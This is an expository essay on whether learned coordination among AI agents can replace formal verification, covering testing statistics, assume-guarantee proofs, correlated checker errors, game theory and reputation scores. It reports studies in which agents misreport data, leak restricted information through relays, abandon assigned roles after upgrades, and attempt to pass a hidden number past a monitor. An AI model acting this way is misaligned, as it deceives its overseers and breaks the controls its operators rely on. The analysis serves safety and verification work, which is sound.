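# Trust and Verification Among Interacting AI Agents: Can Learned Coordination Replace Formal Verification?

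## What trust, learned coordination and verification mean

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, such as a language model that runs programs and sends messages, or a trained controller that steers a robot. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they share an owner or a goal. Coding tools already split jobs among teams of agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect companies' agents to deal more and more with the agents of partners, customers and suppliers.

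An agent in a multi-agent system constantly acts on what other agents tell it. Some people hope that agents can learn, through training or repeated dealings, to cooperate well enough to make that safe, much as colleagues do. Others want someone to prove, or at least independently check, that the system behaves as it should. Whether learned coordination can replace proof depends a good deal on what "trust", "learned coordination" and "verification" mean. The example of a single purchase can introduce all three terms.

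### One purchase

A manufacturer's AI purchasing agent orders aluminium parts for a joint that must break on command to release a rocket's nose cone. The supplier's agent replies that the batch meets the required strength. The purchasing agent can accept the claim, pay a laboratory to check it, or withhold payment until it receives proof.

People also rely on test results they cannot always check themselves, and this has gone badly. NASA's director of launch services remarked that the agency cannot retest every component, so it pays suppliers to test and certify some of them. NASA lost two science satellites, in 2009 and 2011, because the nose cones of their rockets failed to open. The losses came to more than $700 million. Its investigators blamed faulty aluminium from a supplier, Sapa Profiles, which they found had altered test results and issued false certificates. The falsification went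 on for 19 years and affected hundreds of customers. Sapa agreed to pay $46 million but disputes NASA's position.

Each agent in the example has a principal, the person or organisation it acts for. One agent's principal is the manufacturer, and the other's is the supplier. The strength requirement is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The purchasing software can have one too, for instance that it never pays for a batch without a signed laboratory result on file.

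Suppose the two agents trade for a year and nothing goes wrong. The purchasing agent, which learns from outcomes, gradually orders fewer laboratory tests. The supplier's agent finds that a one-page summary gets a faster reply than the full certificate, and the purchasing agent comes to expect the summary. Learned coordination is joint behaviour like this, which agents acquire through training or through experience with each other, without a protocol written in advance. The one-page summary is also a convention, a shared way of acting that each agent follows because the others do. Another layout would have worked as well if both agents had settled on it.

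### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is one agent's reliance on another without checking, and it can be measured by how much checking the agent forgoes. If the purchasing agent used to send every batch to the laboratory and now sends one in ten, its trust has grown, whatever it writes about the supplier in its notes. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust this way, by how often agents paid to check a teammate's work. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats trust in economic terms, so that mistrusting a promise means doing the work of monitoring it, and trusting it completely means not monitoring it at all. Philosophers usually define trust as reliance plus some extra factor with a moral side, a definition that *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) adopts. The narrower definition omits that factor but makes trust measurable.

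Trustworthiness is how far an agent deserves the reliance. An agent can be trusted more or less than it deserves. A buyer who accepts forged certificates trusts too much, while one who spends twenty years testing every batch from an honest supplier trusts too little and wastes money. Trust can also arise without any judgement of trustworthiness. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) gives the example of ChatDev and MetaGPT, where language-model agents play the staff of a software company. Each agent's output becomes the next one's input, with limited checks on whether the content is right. By the measure above, the agents trust each other a lot, and this trust results from how the pipeline is arranged.

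*Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes trust based on an agent's record from trust based on what the agent can do, knows and intends now. For example, a delivery vehicle with an excellent record still won't deliver a parcel if its battery is too low. The paper proposes using the record to narrow down the candidates, then verifying the chosen agent's present abilities. This is sensible when somebody can inspect those abilities, but a buyer usually can't inspect a supplier's.

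### Verification, validation and assurance

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the model covers. Model checking is formal verification by an algorithm that examines all reachable states of the model. With a method like this, engineers could prove that no order of messages leads the purchasing software to pay without a signed laboratory result. The proof would not cover the aluminium itself, so they could not establish that the laboratory told the truth. The company that built NASA's rockets had certificates for its aluminium, but the test results behind them had been falsified.

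*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for bringing proof to AI systems in general, has three parts: a world model that describes the system's surroundings, a specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the world model is. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps guarantees only that the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an ε of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is about 37 percent, even if the proof has no errors. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes among its research aims systems that meet their specification either with certainty or with a guaranteed probability.

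A specification can also be wrong. Suppose it sets only a minimum strength for a joint that has to break on command. A batch of joints could meet the specification and still cause the loss of a satellite because they are too strong to break. Validation means checking whether the system, and the specification itself, meet people's actual needs. A chart from INCOSE, the international society of systems engineers, summarizes verification as "Did we build it right?" and validation as "Did we build the right thing?" NASA tells its engineers to keep asking the validation question throughout a design, especially in the early phases, when changing direction is still inexpensive.

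Assurance is the body of argument and evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. It includes any proof, the test results, the supplier's record and any reasons to think the specification is the right one.

### How much each kind of evidence establishes

Testing establishes least. If the manufacturer's engineers feed the purchasing agent forty awkward orders and it handles them all, they know about forty orders.

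A run of successes puts a statistical limit on a system's failure rate, provided the cases are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. If a system fails on a fraction p of occasions, the chance of n occasions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, that chance drops to 1 percent at about 4,600 occasions. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives this figure for 99 percent confidence that a safety system fails no more than once in a thousand demands. For once in ten thousand, the figure is 46,000. He adds that a system that has run for t hours without failing has, on that evidence alone, an even chance of running for another t hours without failing.

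This approach is impractical for very rare failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With ten copies running at once, it would take about 114,000 years on average to see a single failure.

These calculations also assume that the system stays the same. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat a program as new after every repair and count only the failure-free running time since then. Under this rule, the count keeps restarting for an agent that keeps learning or whose owner replaces its model every few months.

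Having a second agent check the first helps less than one might hope, because both may well make the same mistake if they run on the same language model or read the same forged certificate. Correlated failure means that agents go wrong together because they share a model, data or information. It is an old problem in software. Littlewood cites experiments in which separately developed versions of a program did not fail independently, partly because their designers made similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are hard for everybody.

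A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports or blocks actions that break a rule. A monitor that blocks every payment without a signed result enforces that rule on every actual order, including orders no tester thought of, while testing a sample cannot. But a monitor can enforce only rules it can check from the data available to it, and one that only reports violations will often do so after the money has been sent.

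Formal proof ranks highest by how much a method establishes if its assumptions hold, because it covers every case in the model before the system runs. But a proof applies to a model of the system, while tests, samples and monitors check the running system itself, so a monitor on real payments can easily be more useful than a proof about an inaccurate model. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a formal guarantee applies only under its assumptions about the system's state, its dynamics and the disturbances it may meet.

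### Three settings

Which of these methods anyone can use depends on who owns the other agent and what it is after.

The easiest setting is a team of agents that one operator runs towards a shared goal, such as the manufacturer's own purchasing, stock and accounting agents. The operator can read their instructions, log their messages, test them together and replace them. Most failures here are honest errors that one agent passes to the next.

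The purchasing agent and the supplier's agent, by contrast, belong to different owners with mixed interests. Both owners want the sale to go through, but at different prices, and the supplier's agent may have information about the batch that it has reason to withhold. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for a British research funding programme, covers agents in roughly this position, which have to negotiate and verify despite competing objectives and unequal information. Neither owner can normally look inside the other's agent.

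The hardest setting is a group that includes a hostile or compromised agent. Someone may have built the agent to cheat, or an attacker may have taken over an honest one by planting instructions in something it reads. Such an agent can choose when to cheat, so the next case is not a random draw from the same pool as the earlier ones, and the statistics above no longer apply.

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the rules that bind the agents. These may be one organisation's own rules, rules that several organisations share, or, in the open environment, only those that participants adopt voluntarily. This classification is separate from whether an agent is hostile, since an unknown agent on the open internet may be entirely honest and an agent within a company's own team may have been hijacked.

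### What "replace" could mean

In the strongest sense, learned coordination replaces formal verification if people can do without proof altogether. The manufacturer would then let its agents trade based on habit and track record, perhaps with extensive testing, but without any formal proof.

A milder reading is that people would need less proof. Because its agents have behaved well for a long time, a company might accept a guaranteed probability instead of certainty, or prove fewer properties.

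Or they might need proof only at certain points. Littlewood describes a case from nuclear power. The safety system of the Sizewell B reactor consists of a primary system with 100,000 lines of software and a much simpler hard-wired backup. Nobody would believe a claim that the primary system is perfect, but the backup may be simple enough for a proof. Littlewood's sum for such a design is

P(safety system fails) = P(primary fails) × P(backup is not perfect).

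As an illustration, if the primary fails once in ten thousand demands and the backup has a one in a hundred chance of containing a flaw, the whole system fails once in a million demands. Confirming that by direct testing would take about 4.6 million demands without a failure. The calculation assumes that a flaw in the backup and a failure of the primary are statistically independent, which Littlewood finds more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail independently. In purchasing, the equivalent would be two agents that haggle however they have learned to, with a small program, proved correct, between them and the bank account.

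### The case for learned coordination

Formal verification needs a specification, and nobody can write one for much of what a purchasing agent does. For example, the agent may have to judge what price is fair when a supplier's workers are on strike, or when a late delivery is worth a complaint. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues for proof but grants that "harm" is hard to formalise and that hand-built world models may not be accurate enough for systems that deal directly with people or the economy. Better theorem provers would not solve these problems, because a proof takes the specification and the world model as given.

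Agents that learn can also adapt. When a supplier changes its forms, a fixed protocol may stop working, while an agent with experience of suppliers can often cope. Learned trust also saves effort. In Chen's experiments, the models that checked a reliable partner less over time made faster decisions and scored higher.

Hospitals and building sites rely on training, habit and reputation, without formal proofs of how staff will behave. This is a strong argument for learned coordination, but human groups also have other supports. Reid and colleagues list some of them: narrow permissions, audit trails, and a separation of duties so that no one person can both start and approve an important action. People and companies that don't trust each other also sign contracts, as a researcher points out in ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*. Not all of this carries over to agents, because the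 threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter them, and copies of one agent share its flaws in a way that employees do not share each other's.

### The case for verification

Past good conduct does not guarantee future good conduct. A supplier that has delivered two hundred good batches can still send a bad one, and its good record makes the bad batch more likely to get through, because the purchasing agent has stopped checking. An agent can also fail without any ill will, as with the delivery vehicle that has a low battery.

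A habit that agents learned over ten thousand ordinary orders has had little chance to account for something that happens once in a million. Ferrando and Malvone argue in *Don’t Trust Your Agents, Verify Them* that failures of interaction are often rare, emerge from the combination of agents, and don't show up in testing. They therefore prefer methods that reason about all possible behaviours of the interacting agents. A proof covers even orders that nobody has placed yet, as long as the system and its surroundings fit the model. By contrast, the purchasing agent's habit of skipping the laboratory doesn't come with stated conditions under which it is safe.

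*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defends proof against the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. It argues that every method of making AI safe relies on some assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes those assumptions explicit, so other people can find the wrong ones.

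## Why assuring each agent does not assure the group

It is hard to assure a group of agents by assuring its members one at a time. A proof that an agent meets its requirement assumes that its surroundings behave in certain ways, for instance that the messages it receives are accurate. In a multi-agent system, those surroundings consist largely of other agents, so an agent that passed every test alone may stop meeting its requirement once it joins the group. The group may also need something that no single agent's requirement covers.

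A group of sound agents won't necessarily fail, but someone has to check whether the agents satisfy each other's assumptions and whether meeting their separate requirements is enough to meet the group's needs.

### Two obedient agents and a leak

Suppose the manufacturer runs two more agents. One can read private personnel files but cannot send anything outside the company, and the other can email suppliers but cannot open the files. Engineers test each agent alone and find, correctly, that neither can leak a private file.

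A supplier then asks the email agent when the quality inspector will be back. The email agent asks the file agent, which is allowed to answer questions from inside the company, and tells the supplier that the inspector is on medical leave until March. Both agents obeyed their rules, but the file agent's rule was safe only if recipients kept its answers inside the company, and the email agent's only if it never learned anything private.

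Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal proof of this pattern. If a forbidden result requires two capabilities, two agents with one each can reach it together even though neither could alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades. Spera's company has a provisional patent on a related method. Of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks, 42.6 percent included a step that needed several capabilities at once, so joint dependencies are common, though most are presumably harmless.

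Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested something close to the personnel example, using ten language models. A relay agent took questions from a requester and put them to a specialist agent with wider access. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached a requester who had no right to it. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did. The researchers also gave five customer-service roles their own approval limits and a shared cap on what one customer could receive. In 47 of 60 runs, the combined payments broke the cap, although individual payments could stay within each agent's limit.

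A group can leak a fact that none of its members has. In the scenarios of *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), no single agent can observe the sensitive fact, such as a person's identity or medical condition, but an adversary can work it out from several agents' answers. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) argues that limiting each agent's leakage isn't enough, because every agent in a chain can stay within its limit while the whole chain leaks much more.

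### The arithmetic of chains

Small error rates add up when agents pass work along. If each of twenty hand-offs succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, and any failure spoils the result, the whole chain succeeds with probability

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

For the whole chain to succeed 99 percent of the time, each hand-off would need to succeed about 99.95 percent of the time, or fail about once in 2,000 attempts.

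Real chains can do better, because later agents sometimes catch earlier mistakes. In a sales workflow that Ma and colleagues built, false information entered during a hand-off in 96 cases, and the workflow caught 60 of them before they reached the customer. But mistakes can also become harder to catch as they pass from agent to agent. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false claims through a chain of agents doing financial analysis. Without checking, 60.7 percent of the claims survived to the end, and checking the final output reduced that only to 58.4 percent. By then, earlier agents had turned checkable figures into confident prose, so the checker no longer had the figures it needed to test the original claims. Those figures would still have been available to a checker placed right after the first agent.

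### The arithmetic of checkers

Adding checkers helps a great deal if they err independently. Take three checkers that are each wrong 10 percent of the time and let the majority decide. The majority is wrong if exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent.

If the three checkers always err together, their majority vote is wrong 10 percent of the time, the same as a single checker, so the manufacturer gains no accuracy by paying for the other two.

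Most real panels lie somewhere between. One way to place them is a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth, which *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) uses:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Here k is the number of checkers and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The result never exceeds 1/φ, so with a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand checkers are worth fewer than 2.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a panel of nine models from seven families and found it worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

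Correlated errors also make unanimity less reassuring. Suppose fourteen advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all fourteen will be wrong about once in twenty million questions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated correlated errors and found that this happened about once in 2,000 questions at a correlation of 0.2, and about once in 66 at a correlation of 0.5.

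Independence is plausible when checkers use different information and fail for different reasons. A laboratory that pulls a metal sample apart and a program that compares the invoice with the order are unlikely to make the same mistake. Three copies of one language model reading the same certificate are much less likely to fail independently. They can catch some of each other's random slips, but not a shared misunderstanding or a forged certificate. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) makes the same point, that copies of the final agent cannot compensate for an error they all receive from an earlier stage.

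Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choice. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3 percent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a vote could not identify which one.

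A single model can make somewhat different errors when given different inputs. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used one model to classify speakers at council meetings in three ways, varying the examples and context it was given. The three versions were 84.7 to 86.7 percent accurate, and their majority vote was 87.7 percent accurate. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been about 94 percent accurate.

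### Proofs that rest on other agents

Engineers have a method for the composition problem. In assume-guarantee reasoning, they prove each component correct given stated assumptions about the others, and then prove that the others satisfy those assumptions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent guarantees that refunds stay within an authorized limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorizations. In the usual notation, ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G if A holds. The argument then goes:

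1. ⟨no assumption⟩ policy service ⟨authorizations are valid⟩
2. ⟨authorizations are valid⟩ refund agent ⟨refunds stay within the limit⟩
3. Therefore the two together keep refunds within the limit, with no assumption left about each other.

This spares engineers from examining every combination of the two components' states, a number that multiplies with each added agent. It would also have exposed the leak in advance. To prove that no private data leaves the company, an engineer would need a guarantee that the file agent gives private data only to agents that cannot pass it outside, or that the email agent sends nothing from a private file. Neither agent had such a guarantee, so the proof would have failed.

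Circular assumptions are the main danger. Suppose a payment needs signatures from the purchasing agent and the accounting agent, and each takes the other's signature as evidence that the laboratory has tested the batch. Each agent has been proven to sign only for tested batches, provided that the other does too. If they sign at the same moment, both can sign for a batch that nobody has tested. Neither proof contains an error, because each applies only when the other agent signs correctly, and here neither did.

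The reasoning is no longer circular if each agent may rely only on signatures already on the form, because whoever signs first then needs the laboratory result. The same idea works for any rule that forbids something from ever happening, as long as each agent's proof relies only on what the others did earlier. No agent can be the first to break its rule, because all the others have kept theirs up to that point, and the agent's own proof rules out a violation in that case. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds mutual contracts of this kind for agents that learn, and it limits them to rules about what must never happen.

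Language models are harder to fit into such contracts, because nobody can normally prove what a model will write. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no general method for proving properties of arbitrary groups of agents from properties of their members. It lists adapting assume-guarantee contracts to language-model agents as an open challenge.

### When a partner changes

An agent's guarantee can lapse because a different agent changed. Suppose engineers proved that the accounting agent rejects untested batches, assuming that every order arrives with the full certificate. Then the purchasing agent and the supplier's agent settle on their one-page summary instead. The accounting agent has not changed and its proof is still mathematically correct, but the proof no longer applies because orders now arrive without the full certificate.

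Replacing a model can have the same effect. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse where one agent fetches goods and another packs them. The packer was faster and lost points while it waited. When the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, the packer kept to its role in all ten runs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more capable model, it started fetching goods in nine out of ten. This was a sensible way to avoid the penalty, but such an upgrade would void any guarantee that relied on the packer staying at its station.

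An operator also can't just choose the safest model, because no model was safest across all five workflows that Ma and colleagues tested. With DeepSeek V3.2, 9 of 15 runs ended in an email that misinformed the customer about the status of a discount, compared with 1 of 15 with Grok 4.3. But in a contract-review workflow, DeepSeek V3.2 sent the work to the wrong reviewer in 9 of 24 runs, while Grok 4.3 did so in 19.

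Good records limit the damage. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a structure that lets engineers trace a changed condition, such as a payment provider's access policy, to every contract whose proof relies on it. This works when somebody announces the change, but agents that drift into a new habit usually don't announce it.

### What happens when researchers build the groups

Huang and colleagues set up 15 scenarios to look for failures that come from interaction between agents. In their comparisons, they mostly kept the agents' roles and goals fixed and changed how the agents interacted.

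Their most striking result comes from a medical pipeline of five agents. The second agent proposed a treatment that followed clinical guidelines. The third, which the researchers had instructed to act as a biased senior clinician, proposed a worse one. An auditor and a summarizer then decided the final plan, and they chose the correct treatment in each of ten runs. In ten more runs, the researchers told both that the clinician was highly experienced, while noting that authorities can be wrong, and the two agents chose the worse treatment every time. Testing the auditor without that remark would not have revealed the problem.

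In another scenario, an engineer agent interpreted a technical report, a designer agent turned the interpretation into an advertisement, and a manager agent polished it. The designer and manager saw only the previous agent's output. A separate model scored how far the final text had drifted from the report, on a scale from 1 (fully factual) to 10 (fabrication). Average scores for the five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33, which covers missing constraints and severe inaccuracies. Of the 61 distortions, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations and only 2 were fabrications, and most of the distortion came from edits that seemed reasonable to the agent making them.

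Agents also overused shared resources. Five agents drew on a server with 20 units of computing power, and the server sharply cut everyone's share if their requests totaled more than that. If all five asked for 8 units, each got 2, although each could have had 4 if all had asked for 4. The researchers tried three wordings of the agents' priorities, but none stopped the overuse.

Some of the other results are weaker evidence about composition. A drone agent that relayed map data to a partner misreported 72 of 128 values, but it had been told to care about its own score as well as the team's, and a good test of that agent alone might have caught its dishonesty. One feared failure, agents passing a hidden number past a monitor, never occurred in ten runs, but that experiment used only GPT-4o mini, a weak model by current standards. Many of the conditions had ten runs or fewer, and the researchers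 designed the scenarios to bring out failures. The experiments establish that groups can fail in these ways, but they don't measure how often working groups do.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how a team's structure affects its errors. They ran 260 combinations of model, task set and structure, with the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. A single agent served as the baseline. Agents in independent teams worked in parallel, and their outputs were joined without comparison or voting. Centralized teams reported to an orchestrating agent that checked their work, decentralized teams debated, and hybrid teams did both.

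| Structure | Tasks completed | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The amplification figure of 17.2 estimates, from the text in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It does not mean that teams failed seventeen times as often as single agents. Single agents failed on 53 percent of tasks, so no team could fail more than about 1.9 times as often, and Kim and colleagues put the ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. After they accounted for other features of coordination, such as efficiency and overhead, the amplification figure did not significantly predict success.

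Checking between agents improved accuracy. Teams that used an orchestrator or debate made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6 percent more. But coordination also introduced errors, most of all in hybrid teams, and the teams that checked their work completed about as many tasks overall as a single agent. The kind of task mattered more. Centralized teams did 81 percent better than single agents at financial analysis, which is easy to split into parts, while every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse at planning tasks whose steps depend on each other.

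### Groups that correct their members

Groups can also be far more reliable than their members. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did what its title promises, by splitting a task into single steps and having a language model answer each step repeatedly until one answer was k votes ahead. In the simplest case there are two possible answers and each vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. The right answer then wins with probability

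pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If the model gets one step in ten wrong, a million steps without voting would contain about 100,000 errors. If an answer must lead by eight votes to be accepted, the wrong answer wins about once in 43 million steps, so the chance of completing the whole task without an error is roughly 98 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting on each step can keep errors from compounding along a chain, even when the voters are copies of one model, as long as their errors are random. It fails when the model gets a step systematically wrong. If the right answer gets only 40 percent of the votes, requiring a lead of eight votes makes the wrong answer win 96 percent of the time. Voting also needs steps with definite answers that can be compared. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a theory that fits this kind of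 design but leaves out general debate, where messages can be "persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong". According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), it is still an open question when groups reduce errors and when they amplify them.

Operators can also repair the connections between agents without changing the agents. In the relay workflow, Ma and colleagues used AI agents to diagnose the leak and rewrite the controls so that the question carried the requester's permissions. Unauthorized disclosures fell to 0 in 20 runs, and the requester still got an answer every time. They retested all five repaired workflows with one fixed model setup, and the original failure came back in 3 of 100 runs. New audits of the same runs produced 30 findings beyond the failures that the repairs had targeted.

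## When game theory predicts that cooperation will last

A manufacturer can reconfigure its own agents when they fail together, but not its supplier's agent, which may also stand to gain by cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives conditions under which such an agent still does better by cooperating.

### A deal that repeats

Suppose the two companies trade once a month. The supplier ships either sound metal or cheap metal, and the manufacturer either pays in full or invents a complaint and underpays. Each must choose before seeing what the other has done. The points below represent profit, with the supplier's listed first.

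| | Manufacturer pays in full | Manufacturer underpays |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier ships sound metal | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Supplier ships cheap metal | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The supplier earns more by shipping cheap metal, whatever the manufacturer does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the manufacturer pays in full, and 1 instead of 0 if the manufacturer underpays. The manufacturer has the same reason to underpay. So in a single deal both cheat and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by being honest. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. They call the honest choice cooperating and cheating defecting, and they label the payoffs T = 5 (temptation), R = 3 (reward), P = 1 (punishment) and S = 0 (the sucker's payoff).

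Repetition can make honesty pay. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. The discount factor, δ, is the weight of next month's points relative to this month's. If the companies value all months equally but the trade has a 10 percent chance of ending after each one, δ is 0.9. An agent that keeps cooperating expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ),

and an agent that defects now expects T + δP / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

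δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a δ of 0.9, cooperating brings 30 points and cheating 14. With a δ of 0.25, cooperating brings 4 and cheating 5.3.

When retaliation is milder, agents must be more patient for cooperation to last. Tit-for-tat, for example, starts by cooperating and then copies the other agent's last move. An agent playing against it can alternate between defecting and cooperating to earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which beats steady cooperation unless δ is at least two thirds.

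### What breaks when a condition goes

The argument fails if both agents know which deal is the last. Nobody can retaliate after the final month, so both defect then. That leaves nothing to protect in the month before, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. People don't always follow this reasoning. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, reports that 10 to 20 percent of human players typically still cooperate in a final round they know about. Researchers can also overlook whether players know when the game ends. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared language models with the prediction for a known end, but the second version withdrew that comparison because nobody had told the models when the game would stop.

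Retaliation also requires the same two agents to meet again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when their partners kept changing.

Then there is the question of whether cheating comes to light. Suppose the manufacturer tests a fraction d of the batches and never notices bad metal in the rest. With the payoffs above, the supplier's condition for staying honest becomes

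δ ≥ 1 / (1 + d).

The threshold for cooperation is 0.5, as before, if the manufacturer tests every batch, but it rises to 0.91 if the manufacturer tests only one in ten. So a purchasing agent that learns to trust its supplier, and therefore tests less, gives the supplier less reason to be trustworthy.

False alarms also make cooperation harder to sustain. If the laboratory wrongly fails a good batch with probability q, and permanent retaliation follows, the effect is the same as an extra chance of the trade ending, and the condition becomes δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. With a false alarm in 2 percent of months, cooperation has a 36 percent chance of lasting 50 months.

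Some forgiveness helps cooperation survive accidental defections. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between language models and simple programs, and let the more successful strategies gain copies. When they kept adding an agent that moved at random, a version of tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten grew from two copies to four, while plain tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation stayed at two. In the same tournament without those additions, all three stayed at two, though each tournament ran only once. The drawback is that a forgiving agent also lets some deliberate cheating go unpunished.

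Finally, an agent that cheats can escape retaliation if it can return under a new name. If other agents treat newcomers as honest, cheating every month and re-registering is more profitable than cooperating, unless a new name costs at least (T − R)/δ, or about 2.2 points when δ is 0.9. A new name for a software agent can cost almost nothing. The others then have to be wary of all newcomers, for instance by demanding a deposit or starting with small orders, which also burdens honest newcomers.

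### Many stable patterns, some of them bad

Even when every condition holds, the theory shows only that lasting cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own behavior. Permanent mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ.

According to the folk theorem, as stated in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (2007), sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible mix of payoffs that gives each of them at least what it could secure alone. For example, the supplier might ship cheap metal every third month while the manufacturer always pays in full. The manufacturer then averages 2 points and the supplier 3.7. The manufacturer accepts this because mutual cheating would bring it only 1.

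Stable cooperation can also harm outsiders. When two suppliers' agents keep their prices high because each expects the other to retaliate against a discount, they are cooperating in the game-theoretic sense, at the manufacturer's expense. Affonso cites work by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs came to set prices this way without being told to collude.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) adds that repetition supports cooperation only if the players have suitable expectations of each other, such as a shared norm of tit-for-tat. A manufacturer that has worked out its supplier's δ therefore knows whether honest trade could last, but someone has to observe the two agents' behavior to find out whether they have settled into it.

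### Reputation in place of a shared past

Agents that have never met can still cooperate if each can see how the other treated its earlier partners. For example, a supplier that cheats one customer loses others who find out. According to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this kind of cooperation requires that agents see enough of their partners' past dealings and are likely to play again, though perhaps with a different partner.

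It is less clear how much of each other's history agents need to see. Suppose a manufacturer refuses to pay a supplier known to cheat. If the record shows only that the manufacturer did not pay, the next supplier may punish the manufacturer, and then nobody has a reason to punish cheats. Recording which supplier went unpaid, and what that supplier had done before, avoids this. Tewolde and colleagues note that such details help in theory, but that simpler rules seem to describe human behaviour better.

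Many systems boil the record down to a number. The beta reputation score for an agent with r good and s bad dealings is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The score is an estimate of the chance that the next transaction will be good, starting from the assumption that every rate of honesty is equally likely. A newcomer scores 0.5, and a supplier with eight good deliveries and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75.

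A supplier could honestly deliver a hundred orders worth $1,000 each and then ship cheap metal for an order worth $1 million. Its score would fall from 101/102, or 0.990, to 101/103, or 0.981. Another hundred honest small orders would bring it back to 0.990.

Weighting each deal by its value would lower the score to about 0.09 after the fraud. This would help the next customer, but the victim would have seen a score of 0.990 under either method. Limiting what the supplier can gain from one betrayal would protect customers better. With a δ of 0.9 and the payoffs above, the supplier gets δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) = 18 points more from future cooperation than from future retaliation, so it has a reason to cheat on any order where cheating gains it more than 18 points.

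Scores are also easy to manipulate if nobody checks the reports behind them. Two accounts with the same owner can trade with each other a hundred times and score 0.990 each without any real customers. A rival can cut the score of a supplier with ten good deliveries from 0.92 to 0.5 by filing ten false complaints. An agent that scores 0.3 after two good dealings and six bad ones can register again and start at 0.5.

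### What a clean record proves

If every report is genuine and a supplier has 300 successes and no failures, its score is 0.997. But by the same arithmetic as for failure-free software runs, this record rules out only failure rates above about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If a manufacturer places 10,000 orders a year, about 100 of them could still fail.

If the supplier's agent is honest when little is at stake and cheats when a lot is, even that limit disappears, because its behavior on small orders, whether 300 or 30,000, is no evidence of how it will behave on a large one.

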